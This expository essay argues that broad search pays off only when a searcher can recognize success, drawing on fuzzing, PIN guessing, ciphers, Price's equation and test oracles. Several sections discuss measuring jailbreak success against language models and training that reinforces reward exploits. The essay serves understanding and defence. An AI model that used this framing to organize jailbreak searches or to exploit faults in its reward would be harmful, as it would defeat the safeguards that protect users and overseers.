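# Recognizing success as a precondition for exploiting search breadth

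## Search, attempts and signals of success

A common way to look for weaknesses in software is to feed it bad input in bulk. Suppose a program generates a million malformed video files, and exactly one of them would break a certain video player badly enough for an attacker to take over the computer. An attacker who doesn't know which file it is can only pick one at random to send to a victim. The chance that it works is one in a million, no better than if the attacker had generated a single file. The search becomes useful when the attacker runs the files through a copy of the player and records which one breaks it.

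Searches with this structure also occur when someone guesses passwords, when a company tests the safeguards of an AI model, and when a training process favours some of a model's answers over others. The same terms apply to all of these cases. An *attempt* is one candidate that a search produces and may try, such as an input, a program, a message or a model's answer. *Search breadth*, written N, is the number of different attempts made. An *exploit* is an attempt that makes a system do something that breaks its rules or goes against its designers' intentions. The one bad video file is an exploit, and so is an exam answer that earns full marks through a mistake in the marking scheme.

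A *success signal* is anything available to the search process that depends on whether an attempt worked. In the video case, the signal is the player's crash, provided that someone or something is watching for it. A *recognizer* is the procedure that turns the signal into a decision to keep, use or repeat the attempt. It can be as simple as one line of code that saves a copy of any file that crashes the player. A searcher can have a signal without a recognizer, as when nobody reads the crash log. It can also have a recognizer without a signal, as when a script waits for crash reports from a player that fails silently.

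### What breadth buys

Suppose that each attempt works with probability p, whatever happened to the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them works is the *coverage* of the search:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how much a reported success rate can depend on the number of tries. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to produce a response that its safeguards should have prevented. If p is 1 percent, coverage is 1 percent after one attempt, about 60 percent after 90 and about 98 percent after 400, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

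| Attempts (N) | Coverage at p = 1% | Average number of working attempts | Chance that an attempt picked at random works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 90 | about 60% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 400 | about 98% | 4 | 1% |

The last column does not change. Coverage is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and the formula does not depend on whether anyone has found the success. On average, 400 attempts produce four exploits and 396 failures, so an attempt picked at random is no more likely to work than a single new one.

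The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that p is constant, which are both strong assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it may not describe attackers who adapt, or requests of unequal difficulty. Unequal difficulty affects coverage a good deal. If attempts succeed 2 percent of the time on half of all targets and never on the other half, the average p is still 1 percent, but coverage is about 42 percent after 90 attempts and can never exceed 50 percent.

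Real searches show the same effect. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models try the same problems up to 10,000 times each. Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1 percent with 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, the formula would put coverage at about 86 percent. Evidently the model could solve few or none of the problems outside a small group, which produced the successes. Models in the Pythia family solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts. When attempts do not learn from one another, the formula applied to an average p gives an upper limit on coverage, sometimes one far above the actual figure.

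The same experiments show that producing a correct answer is different from being able to identify it. On a collection of real bug reports from software projects, the share that one model fixed rose from 15.9 percent with a single attempt to 56 percent with 250. This gain was usable because each project came with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, so the successful attempts could be identified. Brown and colleagues had no such checker for mathematical word problems, so they tried majority voting among the answers and reward models, which score other models' answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts, rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from choosing a correct answer on 40.50 percent of problems to 41.41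 percent. Models have improved enormously since 2024 and would score far higher on both measures, but more attempts can still raise coverage while hardly increasing the share of problems for which a correct answer is selected.

### Generator and test

The split between producing candidates and checking them is much older than language models. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used it to define a problem in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test.

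In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can inquire into what he does not know, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Plato's answer was that the soul recollects what it knew in an earlier existence. Newell and Simon answered that a person can have a test for a thing without having the thing. Any chess player can recognize checkmate, but that doesn't mean the player can produce a strategy that leads to it.

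Chess also shows that a searcher with an exact test of success may still need a rougher one to guide earlier choices. Checkmate is usually too many moves ahead to help in choosing the next move, so chess programs rank moves by approximate measures, which Newell and Simon conceded are often wrong.

In the chess example, the test is easy and the generator is hard. Someone who searches for exploits with cheap computing power may face the reverse, with a generator that produces millions of candidates and a test that is slow, unreliable or missing. By Newell and Simon's definition, a person without a test has not yet stated a problem, however many candidates they have generated.

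The psychologist Donald Campbell, who was interested in how knowledge grows, had reached a similar view in 1960 and called the process blind variation and selective retention. *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* reports that Campbell found the same three mechanisms in trial-and-error problem solving and natural selection: one introduces variation, one selects consistently among the variants, and one preserves and reproduces those that survive. *Evolution, creativity, intelligence, and madness* describes all three as necessary conditions. Campbell also held that more numerous and more varied trials give a better chance of a productive innovation, which is close to the coverage formula in words. Variety matters because identical trials, such as a million copies of one file, amount to a single attempt.

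Preservation has no counterpart in Newell and Simon's pair, but it matters in practice. A tester who sees the player crash but has already deleted the file has recognized a success and lost it. Selection must also be consistent, because a process that selects for something different each round cannot build on its earlier selections.

Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell never defined "blind" precisely, never required the variations to be random, and much later tried to replace the word with "unjustified". Trying every four-digit number in order is not random, but the search is blind in the relevant sense because the searcher doesn't know which number will work. Simonton rates a person's advance knowledge of an idea's usefulness from 0 for ignorance to 1 for full expertise, and one minus that value measures how much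 the person learns by testing the idea. At 1 there is nothing to recognize, because the person already knew. The closer the value is to 0, the more the outcome of the search depends on the test.

Psychologists still dispute whether human creativity works in this way. Critics hold that creative ideas are guided from the start, and one psychologist compared the theory to a conventional religious faith. The dispute has little bearing on a program that generates malformed files, because its developers built it to work blindly.

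Campbell also observed that evolution keeps producing shortcuts that stand in for trying the thing itself, which he called vicarious selection. An animal with eyes, for example, can detect a wall without walking into it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, Campbell regarded these later mechanisms as more efficient than the ones they replace, though not necessarily more accurate. The idea bears on the search for exploits. Like these mechanisms, most of the tests that a searcher can run a million times are stand-ins for success that are useful because they are fast, though they are not necessarily more accurate.

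### Where a success signal comes from

A searcher can get a success signal from a classifier's verdict, from a reward or from an observed consequence.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several classifiers, here meaning procedures that decide whether an attack on a language model succeeded. The simplest counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. This keyword matching takes almost no compute and can run on any number of responses, but a response can avoid every phrase on the list without answering the request. For one of the eight attack methods in the study, keyword matching counted 96.0 percent of 150 cases as successes. A judge, which is a language model that decides whether another model's output meets a criterion, counted 2.7 percent. The researchers read 50 of the responses to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request.

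Keyword matching and the judge still disagreed when each request was tried many times. In a separate experiment, the researchers put each of 50 requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 100 times without changing the wording. An attacker relying on keyword matching would have concluded that every request succeeded at least once, while one relying on the judge would have concluded that half did.

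A reward is a number that a grader assigns to an attempt, and in AI training it directly affects the system that made the attempt. For example, a program learning to play an arcade game might have the game's score as its reward. After each round, the training process adjusts the program so that whatever preceded a high score becomes more likely. This adjustment serves as the recognition of success, so no person has to look at any particular round and the program needs no concept of winning. The same process reinforces an exploit if a fault in the game awards points for something its designers never intended, possibly without anyone having looked for one.

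An observed consequence is an event that follows from the attempt. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, gives the example of a thief who has a stolen bank card but does not know which of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes is the right one. If the cash machine accepts a code, the thief knows at once, and this signal is hard to misread. But it carries very little information, because a rejection rules out only the code just tried. The thief cannot close in on the right code and has to go through the list. Because the thief never repeats a code, coverage rises in a straight line, reaching 50 percent after 5,000 codes and 100 percent after 10,000, unless the owner reports the card stolen first.

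Cziko compares the thief with a farmer who wants to know how much fertilizer gives the best crop. Because yield varies by degree, the farmer can add more fertilizer as long as the yield keeps rising, and so find a good amount without trying every possible quantity. The thief would benefit similarly if the cash machine confirmed each digit separately. Ten tries per digit would always be enough, so the thief would need at most 40 tries instead of up to 10,000. A graded success signal therefore reduces the number of attempts a search needs, as well as identifying the successful one.

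The three sources mix in practice. A grader can turn a classifier's verdict into a reward, or run a program and base the reward on the result. The sources also differ in how directly they show success. A thief holding banknotes has succeeded, while an attacker who gets a response with no refusal phrase may have nothing useful.

Someone who makes a great many attempts will probably find one that works, but usually gains from it only if the search has some way to tell it from the failures. There are exceptions, since an attacker who can send all million files to a million people may profit without ever learning which one worked. The signal must also be accurate enough, because a recognizer that is wrong too often leaves the searcher with a smaller set that is still mostly failures.

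## Does a searcher need to recognize success?

The claim that breadth is worth little without a success signal rests on three premises:

1. If each attempt has some chance of working, making more attempts raises the probability that at least one of them works.
2. A working attempt does nothing for a searcher who never uses it.
3. If the choice of which attempt to use does not depend on which attempts work, the chosen attempt works with probability p, however many attempts there were.

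A searcher who has to choose among attempts therefore gains from breadth only if the choice depends at least a little on which ones work.

The premise about blind choice has a one-line proof. Let c₁ be the probability that the searcher chooses attempt 1, c₂ the probability of choosing attempt 2, and so on. The chosen attempt then works with probability

c₁p + c₂p + … + c_N p = p

because the c's add up to 1. The searcher may pick at random, always take the last attempt or prefer the longest file. None of this matters as long as position and length have nothing to do with success.

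Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 works and the searcher makes 10,000 of them. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt works, is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 percent. A searcher that picks an attempt at random still succeeds only 0.1 percent of the time, while one with perfect recognition succeeds whenever at least one attempt works, so its success rate equals coverage.

The argument may not apply if the searcher can work out which attempt is good just by making more of them, or if it doesn't have to choose at all.

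### Can more attempts supply the signal?

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) distinguish coverage from what they call identifiability, whether the available evidence distinguishes a useful candidate from the others. To prove that coverage does not imply identifiability, they construct a case in which all but one of M possible actions work. The generator draws actions uniformly at random, so its output has the same distribution whichever action fails.

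Suppose a method compares two actions, i and j, and picks the working one more than half the time in every such case. It must then pick j more than half the time when i is the bad action, and i more than half the time when j is. But the method receives the same input in both cases, so its probabilities of picking i and j don't change between them, and they can't both exceed one half. Drawing more actions doesn't help, because the extra draws also look the same in both cases.

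A searcher in this construction does well by picking at random, succeeding 99 percent of the time if M is 100. Further sampling cannot improve on that rate in every case. Searches for exploits usually have the opposite proportions, with a few good attempts among many bad ones, and the same reasoning applies with good and bad swapped.

The proof depends on a generator that produces every action equally often. Most real generators favour some answers over others, so frequency can help identify the correct answer, which is why majority voting works. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) found that the attempts included a correct answer for 88 percent of problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45 percent. Voting had reached that level by about 64 attempts and improved little afterwards. The correct answer made up more than half of the attempts on just 20 percent of problems. Voting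 beat that figure only because wrong answers often differed from one another, so the correct answer could be the most common without a majority.

Voting therefore works only when successes are common or failures differ from one another. A search for exploits seldom meets either condition. Files that break the video player are rare, and the most common result of feeding it a bad file is that nothing interesting happens.

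Evidence from outside the set of attempts is more useful. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, make eight attempts at each of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A single attempt solved 67.0 percent of the tasks, and at least one of the eight was correct on 79.0 percent. Judges that criticized and compared the attempts, without seeing the tests that decided the final score, chose a correct one on 76.4 percent. Their improvement over a single attempt was 78 percent of what perfect recognition would have brought.

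A second experiment isolates the effect of the signal. The researchers took a fixed set of attempts by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and gave the judge access to the code of the project that each attempt was meant to repair. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent, and the share of the available gain that the judge recovered rose from 24 to 40 percent.

A searcher also needs at least one correct attempt to recognize. In 89 percent of the tasks that the GPT-5.4 nano system failed, none of its eight attempts was correct, so a perfect judge would have rescued few of those tasks. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised coverage by just 0.2 points. Sunkaraneni and colleagues point out that some tasks may lie in a blind spot, where the model has no chance of success and neither more attempts nor better judging can help.

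### Recognition without a mind

Recognition only requires that the choice of what to keep depend on success. A mechanical process can do this without anybody understanding the results, as in the arcade-game example. Natural selection also does it without anybody inspecting the variants. Animals with a useful trait tend to leave more offspring, so the trait becomes more common because of what it did for the animals that had it.

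Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, put this into an equation that applies to selection of any kind. In the modern notation that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, uses, it reads:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In biology, z is a measurable character of a parent, such as the size of its antlers, and w is the parent's fitness, or relative contribution to the next generation, which averages 1. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when parents with more of the character tend to contribute more offspring, and Gardner defines selection as this term. The other term covers transmission. In it, Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring, and E is an average over all parents.

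The equation applies directly to a search. Let z be 1 for an attempt that works and 0 for one that fails, so its average is the share of attempts that work. Let w be the factor by which an attempt's share of the collection changes when the searcher decides what to keep. Suppose 10 of 10,000 attempts work and the searcher keeps only those. Each working attempt goes from one ten-thousandth of the collection to one tenth, so its w is 1,000, and every failure has a w of 0. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product, 1, minus the product of their averages, 0.001, which is 0.999. The share of working attempts rises by that amount, from 0.001 to 1.

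If the searcher instead keeps 100 attempts at random, the expected covariance is zero, and so is the expected improvement. Those 100 might include a working attempt or two, but only by luck. Gardner removes the effects of chance by averaging fitness over everything that might have happened.

The transmission term matters when either the saved attempts or the target later changes. If the target's owner repairs half of the weaknesses that the ten saved exploits relied on, the average of w times Δz is −0.5, and the share of saved exploits that work falls to one half.

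A very weak dependence can be enough if the process repeats. Suppose working variants leave twice as many copies as failed ones in every generation, starting from the same 10 successes and 9,990 failures. The working share is still only about 0.2 percent after one generation, but it is just over half after ten and 99.9 percent after twenty. Evolution can therefore use advantages that no observer would notice in a single generation.

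Some critics regard the Price equation as empty because it follows from definitions alone. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation predicts nothing about any particular population, but it defines what counts as selection. Following from definitions alone is an advantage for the question of recognition, because it means the equation holds for every search. It can't show that a given search will succeed, but it implies that selection can raise the share of successes only if success covaries with being kept.

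Covariance doesn't require the searcher to try an attempt first. In Price's example, if students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and IQs stay the same during it, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who start and those who finish. Similarly, an experienced attacker might rank untested attempts by how much they resemble ones that worked before, and pick successful ones at a rate well above chance. The attacker's success signal then comes from earlier searches in which somebody saw the results.

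The same covariance appears in machine learning. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) rewrites it as the slope of fitness against a trait, multiplied by how much the trait varies. The paper shows that common training methods, which adjust a model in the direction that improves its score, have the same form. The policy gradient, a method that trains AI systems on rewards, is closely related. Frank also notes that fitness, w, describes what actually spreads, which need not match any intended measure of performance. Selection increases whatever trait covaries with being kept, and that trait may be an exploit.

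### When every key fits

A one-time pad is a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message, and uses each key only once. In a simple version, each element of the key is a number from 0 to 25, and the sender shifts the corresponding letter of the message that many places along the alphabet. Someone who intercepts a six-letter message can, in principle, try all 26^6 keys (about 309 million), and one of them is right, so coverage is 100 percent.

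The interceptor nevertheless learns only the length of the message. Each key turns the six letters into a different string, so the results include every six-letter string, including ATTACK, DEFEND and BANANA. Each comes from exactly one key, and every key was equally likely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the general case in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he defined a cipher as having perfect secrecy if seeing the enciphered message does not change the probability of any possible message. An interceptor who thought ATTACK more likely than BANANA before the search will think so by the same margin afterwards.

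An interceptor can recognize the right key to an ordinary cipher because wrong keys produce nonsense. A cipher that moves every letter by the same number of places has only 25 keys that change anything, and trying them all on an encrypted sentence gives 24 lines of gibberish and one of English. Very few strings of letters are sentences, so a wrong key almost never produces one by luck. This test becomes less reliable as the message gets shorter. An interceptor who tries every shift on the letters GSPH will find both FROG and COLD, and can't tell from the letters alone which is correct.

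The one-time pad's protection depends on the sender using each key only once. If the sender uses one key for two long messages, the interceptor can again test a guessed key by checking whether it turns both into readable text, which hardly any wrong key will do. Honey encryption, a later technique for data locked with guessable passwords, aims to deny attackers a similar test by making wrong passwords produce plausible data.

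Later events can also show which reading was right. If an attack comes the next morning, the enemy learns that the message was probably ATTACK. By then it is too late to prepare, and because the sender never reuses the key, this knowledge doesn't help the enemy read the next message.

### Attackers who use every attempt

The one-time pad confirms the argument only for searchers who have to choose, and some attackers don't have to. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts, each on a different target and with a one in 1,000 chance of working, doesn't need to find out which ones worked. On average ten will, and the chance that none does is less than one in 20,000.

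Breadth here only increases the number of deliveries. The success rate stays at one in 1,000, so doubling the harm takes twice as many deliveries. This can still be well worth doing for the attacker if deliveries cost almost nothing, but hardly worth doing if each one costs money or helps the defenders find the sender.

Between November 1944 and April 1945, the Japanese army released about 9,300 bomb-carrying balloons into the high-altitude winds that cross the Pacific, with no means of steering them. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Balloon Bombs*, perhaps 1,000 reached North America, but only about 285 incidents were reported. The American government and press kept quiet about them, partly to prevent panic and partly to deny Japan information about whether the launches had worked. The apparent failure discouraged the Japanese, who stopped that April. On May 5, one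 of the bombs exploded in Oregon as picnickers dragged it out of the woods, killing six of them.

Those deaths did not depend on anyone in Japan knowing that a balloon had arrived. The lack of news did affect what Japan did next, although it is hard to say how much. The balloons had caused little damage, so the Japanese were largely right to think the campaign was failing. Good information might only have led them to stop sooner, or it might have helped them improve the weapon.

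Accidents can also do harm without being recognized. A tester who feeds malformed files to a program may set off a fault that corrupts other people's data. If the tester is watching only for crashes, they will log the run as uneventful. The attempt worked in that it made the system do something its designers had forbidden, even though no one can repeat it on purpose.

An attacker who can recognize success has several advantages over one who can't. Most basically, they can choose an attempt that works, which matters most when there is only one chance to act. They can also reuse a success. Suppose an attacker wants to break into 100 computers, and any exploit that works on one works on all of them. Sending a fresh attempt each time takes about 100,000 deliveries on average. An attacker who notices the first success needs about 1,000 deliveries to get it and 99 more to repeat it. An attacker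 who needs only one exploit can stop after about 1,000 attempts instead of working through all 10,000. A searcher who can recognize partial success can also build on it.

An attacker does not need to recognize success if attempts take little effort, each one reaches something it could damage, and the attacker does not care which targets suffer. Someone who wants to get into one particular computer still has to find the attempt that works on it.

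### Building on partial success

A lock with four wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, presents the same problem as the thief's bank card. If each wheel clicks at the right number, the searcher needs at most 40 tries instead of up to 10,000, just as if a cash machine confirmed each digit separately.

The saving comes from ruling out many codes with each failure instead of one. If the first wheel shows 3 and the searcher hears no click, they can eliminate all 1,000 codes that begin with 3. The advantage grows quickly with the length of the code. Six wheels have a million combinations, but a searcher who can hear the clicks needs at most 60 tries. If the searcher can also hear which wheel clicked, they can turn all the wheels together, and ten settings, from all zeros to all nines, are enough for a lock of any length.

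The clicks help this much only because each wheel is right or wrong regardless of the others. When the parts interact, as they do in many searches, even a perfect test of the finished product may give little information about the steps towards it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with logic circuits, which take several on-off inputs and produce one on-off output. Running the circuit is an easy way to check whether a complete setting of the inputs turns the output on.

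Suppose a circuit's output is on if either a certain switch or a complicated inner circuit is on. Anyone can solve this by turning on the switch. If a searcher starts by turning the switch off, a solution remains possible only if some setting turns on the inner circuit, and finding out whether one exists is as hard as the original problem for circuits in general. An efficient check that reliably caught such bad steps would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. A searcher can therefore have a fast, exact test for finished attempts but no efficient, reliable way to tell whether a partial attempt can still succeed.

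Partial feedback can also mislead. If a worn wheel clicks at the wrong number, a searcher who trusts the click will settle on that number and never open the lock. One who ignores the clicks and tries every code will eventually open it.

### What makes a signal useful

An inaccurate signal of success can still be valuable if the searcher can consult it repeatedly. Sunkaraneni and colleagues consider a judge that picks the better of two attempts with probability ½ + σ. The majority of r independent votes is then wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). If the judge is right 60 percent of the time (σ = 0.1), 501 votes bring the chance of error below one in 20,000.

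Repeated votes help only if their errors are at least partly independent. A judge with a fixed misconception will repeat the same mistake however often it is asked. In the programming experiment, going from one vote per pair of attempts to three raised the share of tasks solved only from 75.5 to 76.2 percent, and further votes added little. In another test, the judge's preferences matched correctness so poorly that using them was worse than not selecting at all.

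Detail in the evaluation also matters when the searcher is only choosing among finished attempts. On a set of mathematical word problems, the researchers compared a judge that scored each attempt separately with one that compared attempts in pairs. As the number of attempts per problem grew from two to eight, the share of cases where separate scoring produced a tie for first place rose from 56 to 93 percent, leaving the searcher no reason to prefer one of the tied attempts. The paired comparisons continued to recover 77 to 80 percent of the available gain.

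Delay in getting results limits any search in which each attempt builds on the last. A searcher can take more than 86,000 successive steps in a day if each result takes one second, but only one if each result takes a day. Delay matters less when the attempts don't depend on one another, because the searcher can make them all at once and wait.

Checking an attempt can easily cost more than generating it. If an attempt costs one cent to generate and an expert charges $100 to examine it, 10,000 attempts cost $100 to generate and $1 million to check. The effective breadth of the search is then the number of attempts the searcher can afford to check. But judging can also be cheap. In the programming experiment, increasing the votes per pair from one to three raised the cost of the whole process from $0.97 to $1.10 per task.

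The price of a failed attempt can matter more than any of these. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong codes gives the thief a 0.03 percent chance of success, however clear its signal is. More generally, suppose that each failure has a probability q of ending the search, perhaps because it alerts the defenders. The probability that success comes first is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

even if the attacker is prepared to go on for ever. With p at one in 1,000 and q at one in 100, this is about 9 percent, and the search lasts 91 attempts on average. Without the risk of being stopped, the same attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 10,000 attempts. For this reason it matters a great deal whether an attacker can practise on a private copy of the target, where failures alert nobody.

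## The test-oracle problem in software testing

Software testers have their own copy of the target and lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, but they still have trouble recognizing success. For a tester, an attempt succeeds if it makes the program misbehave. A computer can produce a million test inputs overnight, but someone or something then has to decide which of the million results are wrong. A *test oracle* is a procedure that makes this decision, and the *test-oracle problem* is the difficulty of getting one.

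Barr, Harman and colleagues pointed out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015) that researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades and made many advances, but none of these solved the problem of checking the results.

The two tasks need different information. A program that generates inputs can work from the code alone. It can analyse which inputs reach which parts of the code and measure its progress by how much of the code has run. Testers call this measure code coverage, which is different from the coverage of a search.

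To judge a result, a tester also has to know what the program is supposed to do, which the code doesn't specify. A tax calculator's code determines how much tax it computes on an income of $50,000, but the correct amount depends on the tax law. A tester with a precise, machine-readable version of the law could automate the check. Most testers in industry have no such specification, so they check results by hand.

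William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker discussed programs for which no oracle exists or for which using one is too difficult in practice. They include programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Physicists, for example, would not need to run a simulation if they already knew its outcome. According to Patel and Hierons's *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (2018), researchers use "non-testable system" and "oracle problem" interchangeably. Earlier work on the foundations of testing had largely overlooked oracles, so in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (2011), Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl added them to an existing formal description of testing.

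### Soundness and completeness

Barr and colleagues describe testing as a sequence of stimuli and responses. A stimulus is anything that can affect the program's behaviour, such as an input, and a response is anything the tester can observe, including how long the program takes. If TA is the set of all such sequences, a test oracle D is a partial function

D : TA → {true, false}

where "true" means that the behaviour is acceptable. The function is partial because D may give no verdict on some sequences. A printed table of 100 sines can serve as an oracle for a program that calculates sines, but only for those 100 inputs.

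A probabilistic test oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead:

D̃ : TA → [0, 1]

The number can represent the probability that the behaviour is acceptable, which is useful when an exact check would take too long.

The survey evaluates an oracle D by comparing it with the ground truth, G, an imaginary oracle that gives the right verdict on every sequence. D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a) for every sequence a, which means it accepts only acceptable behaviour and so misses no faults. D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a) for every sequence a, which means it accepts all acceptable behaviour and so raises no false alarms. In general, no oracle can be both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither of these oracles is useful.

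These properties correspond to two rates that apply to any search. The *detection rate*, t, is the share of working attempts that a recognizer flags, and the *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of failed attempts that it flags. If an oracle judges every run and a rejection counts as a flag, soundness means that t is 1 and completeness means that f is 0.

Barr and colleagues require only that a probabilistic oracle be correct with probability clearly above one half, because the tester can repeat the check and take the majority verdict. As with repeated votes from a judge, this works only if the errors are at least partly independent.

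### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how they dealt with the oracle problem.

| Kind of oracle | Basis for the verdict | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of what the program should do | 317 |
| Derived | Other evidence, such as documentation, past runs or an earlier version | 245 |
| Implicit | Rules that hold for nearly all programs | 76 |
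| No automatic oracle | A person's judgement | 56 |

A *specified* oracle might come from a rule about stacks, which are lists where a program adds and removes items only at the top. Adding an item and then removing it should leave the stack as it was, unless the stack was already full. A computer can check this rule after every test, but somebody has to write such rules, and specifications quickly go out of date.

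A *derived* oracle is built from whatever evidence is available. When developers change a program, for example, they can treat the old version as the oracle for everything that the change was not supposed to affect. They can also run the program many times and note what is always true, perhaps that an account balance never falls below zero. A tool called Daikon does this, but some of the rules it finds are true only by chance in the runs it analyzed. In one experiment, people judged half of its incorrect rules to be correct.

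A tester can use an *implicit* oracle without knowing what the program is for. Almost no program should crash, freeze or run out of memory, so the same checks work for a video player and a tax calculator. Exceptions include programs designed to find crashes, which may have to crash themselves.

Where there is no automatic oracle, a person has to judge the results, and research has concentrated on reducing that work. One approach removes redundant tests. Another generates readable inputs, because it is easier to see what a program should do with a real name than with a string of random letters. When researchers tried this, people judged the results faster and more accurately with readable inputs.

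The counts measure research interest, which is a poor guide to practical importance. Only 11 percent of the publications were about implicit oracles, but some of the broadest searches in computer security depend on them.

### Fuzzing and the crash

The search with a million malformed video files is an example of *fuzzing*, which means running a program over and over on inputs that it may not be expecting. Barton Miller and colleagues coined the word "fuzz" in 1990 for a program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, set out a general procedure that covers most later fuzzers. For the video player, a typical version would go as follows:

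1. Choose a starting file, usually an ordinary video.
2. Make a changed copy, for example by altering a few bytes or inserting a piece of another file.
3. Run the player on the copy.
4. Check whether the run broke a security rule, and save the file if it did.
5. If the run reached code that no earlier run had reached, add the file to the collection of starting files.
6. Go back to the first step, unless time has run out.

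The fuzzer's last check before repeating uses code coverage, which helps it explore, but only the oracle can show that something has gone wrong. *ToFu* (2026) makes the same distinction in describing a fuzzer for tools that language models use. That fuzzer uses increases in code coverage to guide changes to the input, and an oracle to determine whether the program has violated its security requirements.

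The traditional oracle is a crash. The operating system already detects when a program ends with a fatal error, so the fuzzer can check every run with almost no extra computation and without a reference for what the video should have looked like.

A crash is still an unreliable sign of a memory error. *Magma* (2020), which introduced a collection of real programs for testing fuzzers, gives an example. A program sets aside 16 bytes for a piece of text and stores the text's length immediately after them. It copies in the text without checking that it fits, and later divides 64 by the length. In C, a zero byte marks the end of a text. If the text has exactly 16 letters, the zero byte spills over and changes the stored length from 16 to 0, so the program crashes when it tries to divide by zero. If the text has 20 letters, four letters spill over as well. They corrupt more memory but change the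 stored length to a large number, so the division succeeds and the program keeps running. A fuzzer that relies on crashes to detect errors would therefore miss the worse overflow.

### Making silent errors visible

*Sanitizers* add checks to a program so that it stops when a hidden error occurs. The best known, AddressSanitizer, records which parts of memory the program may use and checks that record before each read or write. This catches many overflows, as well as programs that keep using memory after giving it up. *SyzRetrospector* (2024), a study of automated testing of the Linux kernel, notes that the second error would not normally cause a crash, so the fuzzer would never detect it without a sanitizer. Other sanitizers detect different errors, such as reading memory that the program has not yet filled, or two parts of a program changing the same data at once.

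*SoK* (2018), a review of sanitizers, reports that AddressSanitizer seldom raises false alarms. It does miss errors, and it would normally miss the 20-letter text because the extra letters land in memory that the program is allowed to use. Sanitizers can also have bugs, and *UBfuzz* (Li and Su, 2024) presents a way to find them.

False alarms are more of a problem when the rule is debatable. Another sanitizer flags arithmetic that produces a number too large to store, but programmers sometimes rely on this. *FishFuzz* (2022) mentions a case in the image software JasPer where the flagged behaviour was intended and therefore not a bug.

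Sanitizers help a fuzzer recognize failures, but they also take time to run, which reduces the breadth of its search. Manès and colleagues put AddressSanitizer's average slowdown at 73 percent, so a fuzzer with a fixed amount of computing time can make only about 58 percent as many attempts.

Görz, Mathis and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022). They put 141,278 small artificial faults into open-source programs and ran four fuzzers on them. The best, AFL++, reached 30.9 percent of the faults, meaning it ran the code containing them. It detected 28.3 percent of those, or 8.8 percent of the total. With AddressSanitizer switched on, it detected 34.2 percent of the faults it reached. But it reached fewer faults, probably because it ran more slowly, so the share of all faults detected rose only to 9.1 percent.

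The researchers then examined 100 of the faults that had survived a further day of fuzzing. Eleven did not change the program's behaviour, five might have led to a crash, and the other 84 changed its behaviour in ways that a crash check was unlikely to detect. More attempts would have done little to expose these 84 faults, because the fuzzer could trigger one repeatedly without detecting it.

A fuzzer can also run faulty code without triggering the fault. For instance, dividing by a variable fails only when the variable is zero. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, ran three fuzzers for 24 hours each on programs containing 127 known bugs. The fuzzers reached 77 of the bugs but triggered only 43. The researchers could count both because they had added a small check beside each bug to record when its trigger conditions were met. Such a check is close to an ideal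 oracle, but only someone who already knows about the bug can write it.

Fuzzers keep only what their oracles flag, so the oracle also affects which kinds of weakness people find. *Pipe-Cleaner* (2024) uses the term "crash bias" for fuzzing's tendency to find many memory errors while leaving other security flaws undetected. For example, a login page that lets in anyone who enters a blank password runs without crashing, and no sanitizer will flag it.

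### Oracles from comparison

Testers can catch some of these quieter faults through *differential testing*, in which they give the same input to two programs that are supposed to do the same job and compare the results. If the rules for a video format allow only one response to a file, and one player shows a picture while another reports a damaged file, at least one of them is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which response is right. With three or more programs, a majority vote can suggest which one is at fault.

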